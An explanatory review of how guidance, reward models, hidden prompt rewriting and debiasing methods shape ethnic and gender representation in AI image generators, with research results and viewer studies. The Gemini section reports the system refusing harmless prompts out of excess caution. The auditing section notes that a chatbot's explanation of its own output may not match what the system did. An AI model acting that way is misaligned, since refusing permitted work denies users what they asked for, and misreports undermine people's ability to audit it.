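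We are therefore inferring that guidance adds turbans to pictures of Iranians from the formula and from experiments on other subjects. The inference is plausible because turbans are presumably rare in unprompted pictures and more common in those captioned "Iranian", and the formula predicts an increase in such cases. The argument is weaker for the similar faces in SDXL's pictures of Middle Eastern people because it relies on the concentration effect, which Pfrommer and colleagues and Jin and colleagues studied in objects, animals and scenes.

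If most people generated from an empty prompt look white, guidance would push pictures of other named groups away from that appearance, just as it pushes some occupations towards men because empty-prompt pictures lean female. The people shown could then have darker skin or stronger facial features than those in the training images. None of these experiments tests that prediction.

Guidance alone is also unlikely to explain why a model stereotypes some nationalities more than others, because users normally apply the same guidance scale to all of them. The differences would have to come from what the model has learned about each group, with guidance then exaggerating those learned associations to different degrees.

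Researchers could test the link by generating pictures of "an Iranian person" from the same 1,000 starting noises at several guidance scales and counting how many show turbans. If turbans appeared in 5% of the pictures at w = 1 and 27% at the default scale, guidance would account for most of them. If they already appeared in 27% at w = 1, the cause would lie in the training images, the captions or the text encoder. Pictures at low guidance are often poor, so researchers would need to check whether a classifier used to count turbans can still tell them from blurred hair.

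## Reward models and hidden prompt instructions

A count of turbans at w = 1 would still reflect two other stages that developers add after a generator's main training. They often tune the generator to produce images that score well on a reward model, which rates images for quality, appeal or fit to the prompt. Many products also pass the user's words through a language model before the generator makes an image.

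### From human choices to a score

A reward model learns from people's choices between generated pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the data used to train three common reward models. For PickScore, visitors to a website typed prompts and chose the picture they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated pictures for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. For the Human Preference Score (HPS), annotators ranked pictures from ten generators, with image quality counting more than fit to the prompt.

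Training usually gives each picture a score r, so that the probability of people preferring picture A to picture B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two pictures have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring picture to 73%. The data on people's choices doesn't include their reasons. If people chose sharper pictures, and those pictures also tended to show people with lighter skin, the model could learn to reward light skin as well as sharpness.

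Developers can use the scores to remove images from the training data, or to pick the best of several pictures before the user sees any. They can also tune the generator itself to earn higher scores. If the tuning penalises departures from the original generator, the ideal result is:

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Here p(x) is how often the original generator produced picture x, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a generator draws light-skinned and dark-skinned doctors equally often, and the reward model scores the light-skinned ones 0.5 points higher. With β = 0.25, tuning multiplies the odds of a light-skinned doctor by exp(0.5/0.25) = exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises their share from 50% to 88%.

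### Pictures that turned White during optimisation

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this kind of pressure with ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise a picture's score. They used 15 occupations and three fast generators that draw in one step, including SDXL-Turbo. The test had four steps:

1. FLUX.1 drew reference pictures from explicit prompts, such as one for a Black female doctor.
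2. A search found starting noise from which the fast generator drew a similar person, although the prompt now mentioned only a doctor.
3. ReNO changed that noise in 100 small steps to raise the reward score, using the same plain prompt.
4. CLIP compared the pictures before and after with photographs of real people who had stated their own race and gender, and assigned each picture to the closest group.

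With HPS as the reward model, 89.2% of the pictures that began as non-White ended as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. The great majority of pictures that began as White stayed White.

The researchers also ran ReNO in reverse, to lower the score, and non-White people then mostly kept their perceived race. With HPS and ImageReward, more of the other pictures changed to show people perceived as Black. Whether ReNO raises or lowers the score therefore matters. Drift alone can't explain the result, even if the noise from the second step was so unusual that any change to it might return the generator to its default doctor. But ReNO pushes each picture hard towards a high score, so picking the best of four pictures, for example, would probably have a much weaker effect.

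The researchers also scored sets of existing pictures in which the people differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward gave pictures of White people the highest average scores and pictures of Asian people the lowest, even when the text was an insult such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to estimate whether a picture shows the text, ranked pictures of White people highest for positive words but much lower for negative ones. The pictures within a set sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, so race may not explain every gap in scores.

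None of these race tests used a prompt that named an ethnic group. They show that reward models can change who appears as a doctor, but not whether these models give higher scores to images with turbans when the prompt says "Iranian".

### Higher scores for attractive faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) looked for a bias in the human choices themselves. In an online survey, 47 people each ranked 20 sets of four faces and then rated how attractive each face was. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in every set were real photographs.

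Participants tended to rank the real photograph of the face they found more attractive above the other real photograph, even when asked to judge only image quality (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when they were asked to judge by aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

The researchers then edited 100 celebrity photographs, changing one of 40 features at a time, and scored the resulting 16,000 images. For four of the five preference-trained models, the "attractive" edit correlated most strongly with the score.

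| Reward model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Several of these models started from CLIP, which showed no such pattern. This suggests that the bias came from the human comparisons. Editing a face for attractiveness may also change other things in it, but HPSv3's scores still correlated with human labels of attractiveness on unedited photographs, at 0.35.

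Optimising for a reward model's score can override the prompt. The generator PixArt-α at first followed the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", and its images had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87.

There is less evidence on ethnicity. Mannering and colleagues used PickScore to tune a small generator of celebrity faces and compared 1,000 faces before and after tuning. The faces became younger and more female, and non-White faces often became White. In a test with PixArt-α, a classifier labelled every face White even before optimisation, so the test couldn't show whether optimisation made faces Whiter. The attractiveness labels also reflect the tastes of particular annotators, and would partly measure skin colour if those annotators favoured light skin.

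These preferences could reach many users. Most models on the open-weight leaderboard of LMArena, a site where people compare pictures from two models and vote for one, have had some form of preference tuning. The votes may have the same bias. In a simulated leaderboard, attractive generated faces beat less attractive real photographs by about 124 rating points.

### From image preferences to video models

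*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces preferences from human comparisons to reward models and then to a video generator. Annotators chose pictures of White people most often, in 43.3% of choices in the HPS data and 40.1% in the PickScore data. These shares alone don't show that annotators preferred such pictures, because White people may have been just as common in the pictures they rejected.

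The researchers tuned a fast version of the video model VideoCrafter-2 with each of three reward models. They generated videos of 42 activities, such as baking and fishing, and had three vision-language models judge the main character's gender and ethnicity. The table shows the scores converted into percentages.

| Video model | Men, when the prompt named an ethnicity | White people, when it named none |
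|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 89% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% | 88% |

The gender results match the biases in the reward models' scores. HPSv2.0 scored pictures of men higher, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored pictures of women slightly higher. Cai and colleagues also built one reward model to score men higher and another to score women higher. The same video generator showed 98% men after tuning with the first and 65% after tuning with the second, so the reward model very probably caused the shift.

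The share of White people hardly changed after tuning with either version of HPS, although the published ethnicity scores make it look as if both greatly reduced their overrepresentation. Each score is a group's share minus an equal share, and the values add up only if the equal share is divided among the groups that appeared in that model's videos. Four groups appeared before tuning and two after tuning with either version, so the equal share rose from 25% to 50%. The percentages in the table come from adding the equal share back to each score. With 420 videos per model, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so even the rise to 93% could be due to chance. Black and East Asian people, who together made up about 3% of the original videos, no longer appeared after tuning with either version.

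HPS also ranked groups differently in the two studies. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranked White people highest, but Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 gave White people below-average scores and Middle Eastern people the highest in pictures made with FLUX. The FLUX pictures showed whole scenes, and their prompts named an ethnicity, so clothes and surroundings may have differed between groups as well as faces. A reward model that gives higher scores to ornate dress or rich colours could then favour the most stereotyped pictures of a group, though neither study tested this.

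### Instructions that come before the user's words

In a chat product, hidden instructions can change a prompt by having a language model rewrite it before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* has a harmless example. The user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the revised prompt adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and asks for a heartwarming style. The same process can add an ethnicity to a request for a picture of a family.

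The other way to add hidden instructions is through the text encoder, which leaves no rewritten prompt to read. Some newer open models, such as Qwen-Image, use a language model as their text encoder. It processes the user's prompt together with a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) and produces an embedding that guides the image.

In *Aligned but Stereotypical*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four models that use language models as text encoders with four that use older encoders. They wrote 1,024 prompts, from "A botanist" to long descriptions, and generated ten pictures per prompt with each model. They used a vision-language model to classify gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, leaving out any attribute the prompt specified. The models with language-model encoders produced a less even mix at every level of prompt detail, and Qwen-Image's was the least even.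 Specifying one attribute also reduced the variety in others. For example, "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

The two sets of models also differ in training data and tuning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the system prompt. Removing the system prompt from the same model is a better test, and doing so weakened the association between neutral prompts and gender in the text embeddings. The table shows the effect on variety for the shortest prompts, measured by the average CLIP similarity between pictures. The last column shows the results with a replacement instruction, which the language model writes for each prompt to avoid stereotypes.

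| Model | Default system prompt | No system prompt | Replacement instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.895 | 0.882 | 0.856 |
| SANA1.5 | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.744 |

Removing the default instruction made pictures slightly more varied, and replacing it had a larger effect. For the longest prompts, however, Qwen-Image's pictures became slightly more alike without a system prompt, as their similarity rose from 0.934 to 0.939. Much of the sameness must therefore come from elsewhere in the model.

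Park and colleagues also turned the embeddings of neutral prompts back into text. The demographic attributes in that text matched those in the pictures 64% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the bias passes from text to image. This is weak evidence without a figure for chance agreement. If 80% of the texts described men, 80% of the pictures showed men, and the rest were of women, the texts and pictures would match on gender 68% of the time even if they were unrelated.

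### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of this kind of intervention was an attempt to add diversity. Google launched image generation in its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024, using its Imagen 2 model. Users soon posted pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* (Science News Explores) describes a request for the crew of Apollo 11, who were three white men, that produced a white man, a Black man and a woman. By 22 February, Google had paused the feature amid criticism from Elon Musk and others (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

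A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want only one ethnicity. He said it failed because the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting, and because the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

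Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked or quote any text that Gemini added to prompts, so it is unclear whether Google had retrained the image model, instructed the chatbot to rewrite requests, or both. Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate images of people and promised to test it extensively before restoring it. The feature was still unavailable in May 2024.

The Apollo picture is wrong because the request identified three real people. The same mix would be reasonable for "three astronauts". An instruction for every picture of people applies equally to both requests unless the language model first identifies what the user has already specified.

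### Prompt rewriting at OpenAI and other companies

OpenAI had tried something similar in July 2022, when it announced a change to DALL·E 2 for requests that described people without giving a race or gender. The change was meant to reflect the diversity of the world's population. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) also recounts how the researcher Derek Leben extracted ChatGPT's image instructions in December 2023, which required the model to specify each person's gender and ancestry and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". That rule was gone in January 2024. The same month, a developer who had asked for a child named Kate making pizza with friends reported that the prompt had been rewritten to include Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern children.

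An equal split among ancestries doesn't match the population of any particular country, so a rule requiring one would make an image of friends in rural Japan look wrong. According to Popular AI, OpenAI acknowledged in March 2025 that its demographic choices might not suit particular cultures or places.

Companies' 2026 documentation discloses that chat models rewrite image prompts but reveals less about the instructions those models follow. OpenAI tells developers that a chat model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt before GPT Image 2 or a related model generates the image. The revised text appears in a field called `revised_prompt`. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same field for OpenAI models on its cloud service, where some image models don't return it. xAI also states that its chat model writes the image prompt, and it lets developers who already have the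 exact wording they want use the image model directly.

Google's Imagen can rewrite prompts too, but Raghavan's account includes no comparable text for Gemini. OpenAI safety-tested Images 2.5 on prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and other policy areas, but the system card gives no results on which groups appear in its images or how they look.

### When the stages cancel out

Hidden prompt instructions and reward models can have opposite effects on diversity. A hidden instruction may turn "a family" into a prompt with a "Black father" or an "Asian mother", as the media scholar Roland Meyer told Science News Explores, while a reward model such as HPS may score images of White faces higher.

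Suppose a generator shows non-White people in 20 of every 100 pictures of doctors, and rewriting the prompts raises this to 50. A reward filter then keeps 80% of the pictures of White doctors and 20% of the others, which leaves 40 White and 10 non-White doctors, so the final share is again 20%. An auditor who sees only the pictures would find the same share in a system with neither stage, but turning off rewriting in the first system would sharply reduce the share of non-White doctors.

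Prompt rewriting and reward models can also reinforce each other. If rewriting adds "fondue" and "chalet" to a prompt about Switzerland, and a reward model scores picturesque scenes higher, both push the image towards the same stereotype.

An auditor who can see the revised prompt can check whether the language model added the word "turban" before drawing began. If the word isn't in the prompt, the turban could have come from the training data, guidance or reward tuning. The chatbot's own explanation of why it drew a turban can't establish the cause, because it may not describe what the system did.

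To separate the effects of the stages, an auditor would need to run the original and revised prompts from the same starting noise through the generator before and after tuning, each time with the reward filter on and off. Researchers can do parts of this with open models, as Park and colleagues did with system prompts and Cai and colleagues did with reward tuning. For a closed product, the company would have to provide the generator from before tuning and a way to switch off each stage.

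## Attempts to correct the images and their effect on viewers

Rewriting prompts or removing a reward filter can change which groups appear in a set of pictures while leaving the members of each group as alike as before. Balancing how often groups appear and widening the variety within each group are separate aims, and an average similarity score for the whole set can confuse them. Suppose two faces from the same group have an average similarity of a, and two faces from different groups have an average similarity of b. If p is the share of each group in a large set of pictures, then:

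overall similarity = a · Σ p² + b · (1 − Σ p²)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.6 between pictures of people from the same group and 0.2 between pictures of people from different groups. If one group makes up 80% of the pictures and five others make up 4% each, the overall similarity is 0.46. Giving all six groups equal shares lowers it to 0.27, although the people within each group look as alike as before.

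### SDXL-Inc and equal shares of each group

AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of SDXL called SDXL-Inc to balance races and genders in its pictures. They used SDXL to draw people in 21 professions for every combination of six races and two genders, producing 12 collections. They then fine-tuned SDXL separately on each collection, using captions that named only the profession. The weights from the collection of Indian women, for example, were trained to produce an Indian woman when a user requests "a doctor". For each new picture, SDXL-Inc picks one of the 12 sets of weights at random. Users can set the odds to aim for any mix, and the researchers tested an equal mix.

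They also tried a version that needs no training, in which GPT-4 adds a random race and gender to prompts that don't specify them. The table shows the results for doctors. An equal split would give each group 16.7%.

| Perceived race of doctors | SDXL | SDXL-Inc | SDXL with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62.3% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 22.6% | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| Black | 6.1% | 17.5% | 16.9% |
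| Indian | 3.9% | 17.3% | 16.9% |
| Latinx | 3.1% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Asian | 2.0% | 15.1% | 16.7% |

SDXL-Inc also represented groups more evenly for words outside its fine-tuning data, such as "winner" and "criminal". It was less reliable with unusual prompts. Across five of these, 76% of the pictures showed the race that the chosen weights were meant to produce, but only 60% did for "a person with green hair and eyeglasses". An earlier method, ITI-GEN, averaged 50% on the same prompts.

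An equal split across races can be as wrong for the setting as Gemini's historical pictures were. For example, SDXL drew 92% of sushi chefs as Asian, and SDXL-Inc reduced this to 17%.

### Whether SDXL-Inc inherits SDXL's sameness

SDXL-Inc was trained on SDXL's own pictures of each group, so it probably repeats their lack of variety. If SDXL gives nearly every Middle Eastern man a beard, for example, the weights for Middle Eastern men are trained on pictures that include few clean-shaven men. This is an inference, because AlDahoul and colleagues report similarity scores for SDXL but not for SDXL-Inc. They could check it by scoring 1,000 SDXL-Inc pictures per race with the same face encoder.

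The shares of Latinx people suggest that SDXL-Inc inherited some of SDXL's faults. Middle Eastern and Latinx doctors together make up 33.3% of SDXL-Inc's doctors, the expected share for two of six equal groups, but the classifier labelled most of them Middle Eastern. The weights for Latinx people therefore seem to produce many faces that look Middle Eastern, at least to the classifier. The classifier had the same trouble with SDXL's own pictures of Latinx people. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that SDXL may have been trained on pictures labelled Latinx that closely resembled Indian and Middle Eastern people.

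Fine-tuning may have made this confusion worse. The Latinx share was lower with SDXL-Inc than with GPT-4's rewritten prompts in 22 of the 25 professions for which the researchers give both figures. GPT-4 adds the group label to the prompt, so SDXL generates the person directly from that label. SDXL-Inc was fine-tuned on images that SDXL generated from such prompts, and this extra step could lose some of the features that distinguish a group. Rewriting the prompt can't add variety within a group either, because SDXL still generates every image.

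### SDXL-Div and photographs of real people

To address sameness, AlDahoul and colleagues created SDXL-Div by fine-tuning SDXL on photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of 70,000 faces that vary widely in age, race and background. The collection has no race labels, so they assigned them with their own classifier and used captions such as "a photo of" a Middle Eastern person. They list about 16,000 labelled photographs, ranging per racial group from 1,551 of Middle Eastern people to 4,071 of White people.

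The faces became more varied for every race. Mean similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latinx faces, the two largest drops. Without scores for real photographs from the same encoder, it is unclear how much further mean similarity should fall.

Errors in the labels could also account for some of the extra variety. The classifier correctly labelled 78% of the photographs in a separate test collection, and it did worst on Latinx and Middle Eastern faces. If it labelled some Italian and Indian men as Middle Eastern, SDXL-Div would have learned to draw Italian and Indian faces when prompted for a Middle Eastern man. The pictures would be less similar to one another, but also less accurate. The classifier may also have missed Middle Eastern people whose faces didn't fit its learned pattern for the group, which would have kept some real variety out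 of the training data. People from each group could check a sample of the labels to see which error was more common.

The captions specified close-up headshots, so SDXL-Div probably learned more about faces than about clothes, homes or occupations. It may do little to remove the robes on soccer players or the broken cars beside Ethiopian men. AlDahoul and colleagues did not combine their two models, but developers could train the 12 sets of weights on pictures from SDXL-Div or on real photographs instead of on pictures from SDXL.

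### Steering a batch towards chosen shares

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, propose a method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged and corrects the mix of people while it draws. The user describes each group in a sentence, such as "a photo of a black person", and adds a neutral sentence about a person. An image-text encoder similar to CLIP turns the sentences into embeddings. The direction for each group is:

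Δ = [E(group sentence) − E(neutral sentence)] / |E(group sentence) − E(neutral sentence)|

At each step, a small added network predicts m, the embedding of the finished picture, from the generator's internal activity. The product m · Δ measures how strongly the picture is heading towards that group. In a batch of 100 pictures with four groups and equal targets, the program assigns 25 pictures to each group to give the highest total score. It then pushes each picture towards its assigned group, which is usually one the picture already resembles, as far as the quotas allow.

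d'Audiffret and colleagues tested race on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts for the faces of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. They measured the distance between the average classifier output and an equal split among White, Black, Asian and Indian people. Their method reduced this distance from 0.558 to 0.195. A mix with 73% in one group and 9% in each of the others would score about 0.558, and a mix with 42% in one group and 19% in each of the others would score about 0.195. A standard measure of image quality improved slightly. They call their result the lowest for race in the comparison, but their table lists 0.175 for an earlier method, which needs separate training for each attribute and produced poorer images.

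The researchers tested who appears in images of an occupation, and they set no target for Middle Eastern or Latino people. They don't report how varied the faces were within each race. A prompt for "an Iranian man" would need different sentences, perhaps one for a bearded man and one for a clean-shaven man, and the user would already have to know which features to balance.

The method is also limited to pictures that the generator can draw. After correction, 51% of doctors were women, but so were 71% of nurses and 77% of receptionists. The correction worked less well for nurses and receptionists because Stable Diffusion almost never draws men in these jobs unless the prompt specifies them. It might also work poorly for Middle Eastern men in business suits if the generator rarely draws them.

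The sentences could introduce stereotypes. If the encoder links "an Indian person" with bindis and saris, steering more pictures toward that phrase would raise the share of Indian people while making them look more stereotyped. d'Audiffret and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder their method depends on is biased, but they did not test for this effect.

Steering one feature can also change another. In a smaller generator of celebrity faces, the strongest push to balance people with and without eyeglasses raised the majority gender's share from about 57% to 74%. Steering can make pictures more alike too. In one set of examples, balancing gender left every face looking straight at the camera. The researchers therefore add a second push towards unusual pictures. It takes an unfinished picture, adds noise, predicts the result again and rewards disagreement between the two predictions:

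diversity = 1 − m(first prediction) · m(second prediction)

For celebrity faces balanced by gender, this raised the Vendi Score from 6.26 to 6.43. It increased the running time by 3% to 12% in the largest tests.

To prepare the method for Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating 50,000 pictures took 6.2 hours and training the added network took 11 hours, both on one high-end graphics processor. Once trained, the network works for any feature the user can describe. Generating 2,000 corrected pictures took 37 minutes. However, the quotas apply to a batch, so they do little for someone who asks for a single picture. According to the ethics statement, the tool could also be used to set a group's share to zero.

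### Spreading a batch apart with a determinant

A different approach ignores groups and tries to make all the pictures for one prompt differ from each other. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, adjust the starting noise of a batch before generation begins. For each grid of noise, the generator makes a rough one-step prediction z of the finished picture, and the program calculates how similar every two predictions are:

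S_ij = exp(−|z_i − z_j|² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The program then changes the noise to make the determinant of this table of similarities as large as possible. The determinant is a number that measures the volume spanned by the items in the table. It is 1 when the pictures have nothing in common and close to 0 when at least one of them adds almost nothing new.

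Three pictures show how the determinant of the similarity matrix differs from the average similarity. Suppose pictures A and C have a cosine similarity of 0, and B has a similarity of 0.71 to both. The average is 0.47, but the determinant is 0 because B's embedding is a mixture of the other two. If all three similarities were 0.47, the average would be the same, but the determinant would be 0.54. Methods that only push pairs apart respond weakly to B's redundancy.

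Without a limit, the search would move towards noise that produces broken pictures. A second term therefore penalises predictions that stray far from the original ones:

loss = −log det(S + εI) + λ Σ |z_i − z_i(original)|²

The tiny number ε keeps the calculation stable, and λ sets the balance between variety and similarity to the original pictures. Lee and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 captions of everyday scenes, with five pictures per caption, or three for SDXL. The Vendi Score can't exceed the number of pictures.

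| Model | Vendi Score, before and after | Mean similarity, before and after | ImageReward score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.74 → 4.80 | 0.151 → 0.123 | 0.109 → 0.109 |
| SDXL | 2.86 → 2.89 | 0.203 → 0.172 | 0.778 → 0.744 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 4.25 → 4.40 | 0.294 → 0.254 | 1.050 → 1.011 |

The pictures became more varied with all three models, though ImageReward's scores fell slightly for two of them. The determinant itself contributed little in batches of five. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version that only pushed pairs apart, with everything else unchanged, reached 4.801, compared with 4.802 for the determinant. The method needs no training, but every adjustment of the noise requires another pass through the network for each picture in the batch.

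The extra variety made the generated pictures more useful for training classifiers. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pet breeds from one real photograph and 16 generated pictures per breed. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% with ordinary generated pictures to 54.2% with the more varied ones. In a similar test with bird species, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 26.3%.

These tests involved everyday scenes, pets and birds, not ethnic groups. The rough predictions mostly capture layout and dominant colours, so the method might vary the background and the colour of the robes in pictures of Middle Eastern men while leaving every man with a beard. The turban and beard appear early in FLUX.1's picture of an Iranian person, which suggests this could happen.

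### More variety than the real group has

With both methods, a diversity score can improve while the pictures get worse. When Lee and colleagues removed the penalty for straying from the original predictions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached its highest Vendi Score, 4.81. With Stable Diffusion 3, the same change produced cartoon-like pictures and corrupted colours. d'Audiffret and colleagues tested an older diversity method on celebrity faces and scored the results by their distance from rare real photographs. The setting with the best score left visible flaws in the pictures.

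Sharp, realistic pictures can also vary in ways that don't match the real population. Scores based on how evenly a feature is spread are highest when half the pictures have it. A generator that maximised such a score for turbans would therefore put them on half of the Iranians it depicted, 250 times the real-world rate that Dehdashtian and colleagues used.

Blending can also raise a diversity score. A set of Kazakh outfits becomes more varied if some of them include Uzbek hats or Russian embroidery, and an encoder cannot detect that nobody wears these combinations. The program needs information about the real group, either from accurately labelled photographs or from people who know the culture. SDXL-Div at least learns from real faces, whereas the determinant method can use only the range of images the generator already produces.

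### Estimates after seeing six pictures

In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether the pictures affect what people believe. They preregistered four experiments, recording their plans in advance, and recruited US residents whose native language was English. Participants saw six pictures, answered a few questions about each one and then estimated a percentage.

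| People in the six pictures | From SDXL | From the corrected models | Percentage to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | All White | One from each of six races | White people in that occupation in the US |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors | All men | Three men and three women | Men in that occupation in the US |
| Middle Eastern men | All with beards | Varying facial hair | Middle Eastern men with beards |
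| Middle Eastern women | All with head coverings | Three with head coverings | Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings |

The corrected pictures came from SDXL-Inc in the experiments on occupations and from SDXL-Div in those on Middle Eastern people. For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

In all four experiments, people who saw the corrected pictures gave lower estimates than people who saw no pictures. SDXL's ordinary pictures raised the estimates for beards, head coverings and men in occupations, but had no significant effect on estimates of the White share of an occupation. Participants may already have expected most American chefs, dietitians and journalists to be White, in which case six White faces would have given them little new information.

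The researchers told some participants that AI had made the pictures and others that an artist had. The label made no significant difference in any experiment. They chose the number of participants to detect a medium effect (half a standard deviation), so the label could still have a small effect.

AlDahoul and colleagues report the results as box plots and significance levels, without average differences in percentage points or standardised effect sizes. The results therefore show the direction of the shifts but not their average size, such as how many percentage points the images of six bearded men added to viewers' average estimate.

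They describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but an estimate becomes less biased only if it moves closer to the truth, and they don't compare the answers with real figures. The corrected pictures of chefs showed one White person in six, far below the White share of the US population. If participants in the comparison group had guessed the real share correctly, these pictures would have made estimates less accurate. The experiments support the conclusion that people's estimates moved towards whatever mix they had just seen.

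The questions may also have strengthened the effect. Participants described the facial hair of each of the six men just before estimating how many Middle Eastern men have beards, so they paid more attention to beards than someone scrolling past the same pictures would. Some may also have treated the pictures as a hint about the expected answer. The comparison group had neither the pictures nor the questions about them, so the design can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the questions.

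### Related experiments and lasting attitudes

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a related experiment with a better-matched comparison group. One group saw 100 pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the other saw 100 fractals. Thirty observers had sorted the managers by race and gender, and 85% were White men. This set reflects the model's usual output better than six uniform pictures chosen by researchers. The experiment concerns social judgements about an occupation, not estimates of how many people in an ethnic group share a feature, so it is not a direct replication.

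*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, which looks at the pictures people choose, combines 1,110 pictures from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva with five preregistered experiments on 2,994 US adults. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotyped. Awareness of the problem alone did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. Knowing about a stereotype is different from knowing that AI made a picture, but both results suggest that changing the pictures has more effect than telling people about them.

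AlDahoul and colleagues asked only people in the United States for estimates, immediately after showing them the pictures. People in Cairo or Tehran, who see Middle Eastern men every day, would probably rely much less on six pictures. The experiments also didn't test whether the shift lasted until the next day, or whether it changed how participants felt about Middle Eastern people or treated them. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024), which examines visual media more broadly, presents lasting change as a possibility based on cultivation theory, the idea that repeated exposure to media gradually shapes how people see the world. Testing this for generated pictures would require showing them to people over weeks or months and measuring their attitudes well after the last picture.
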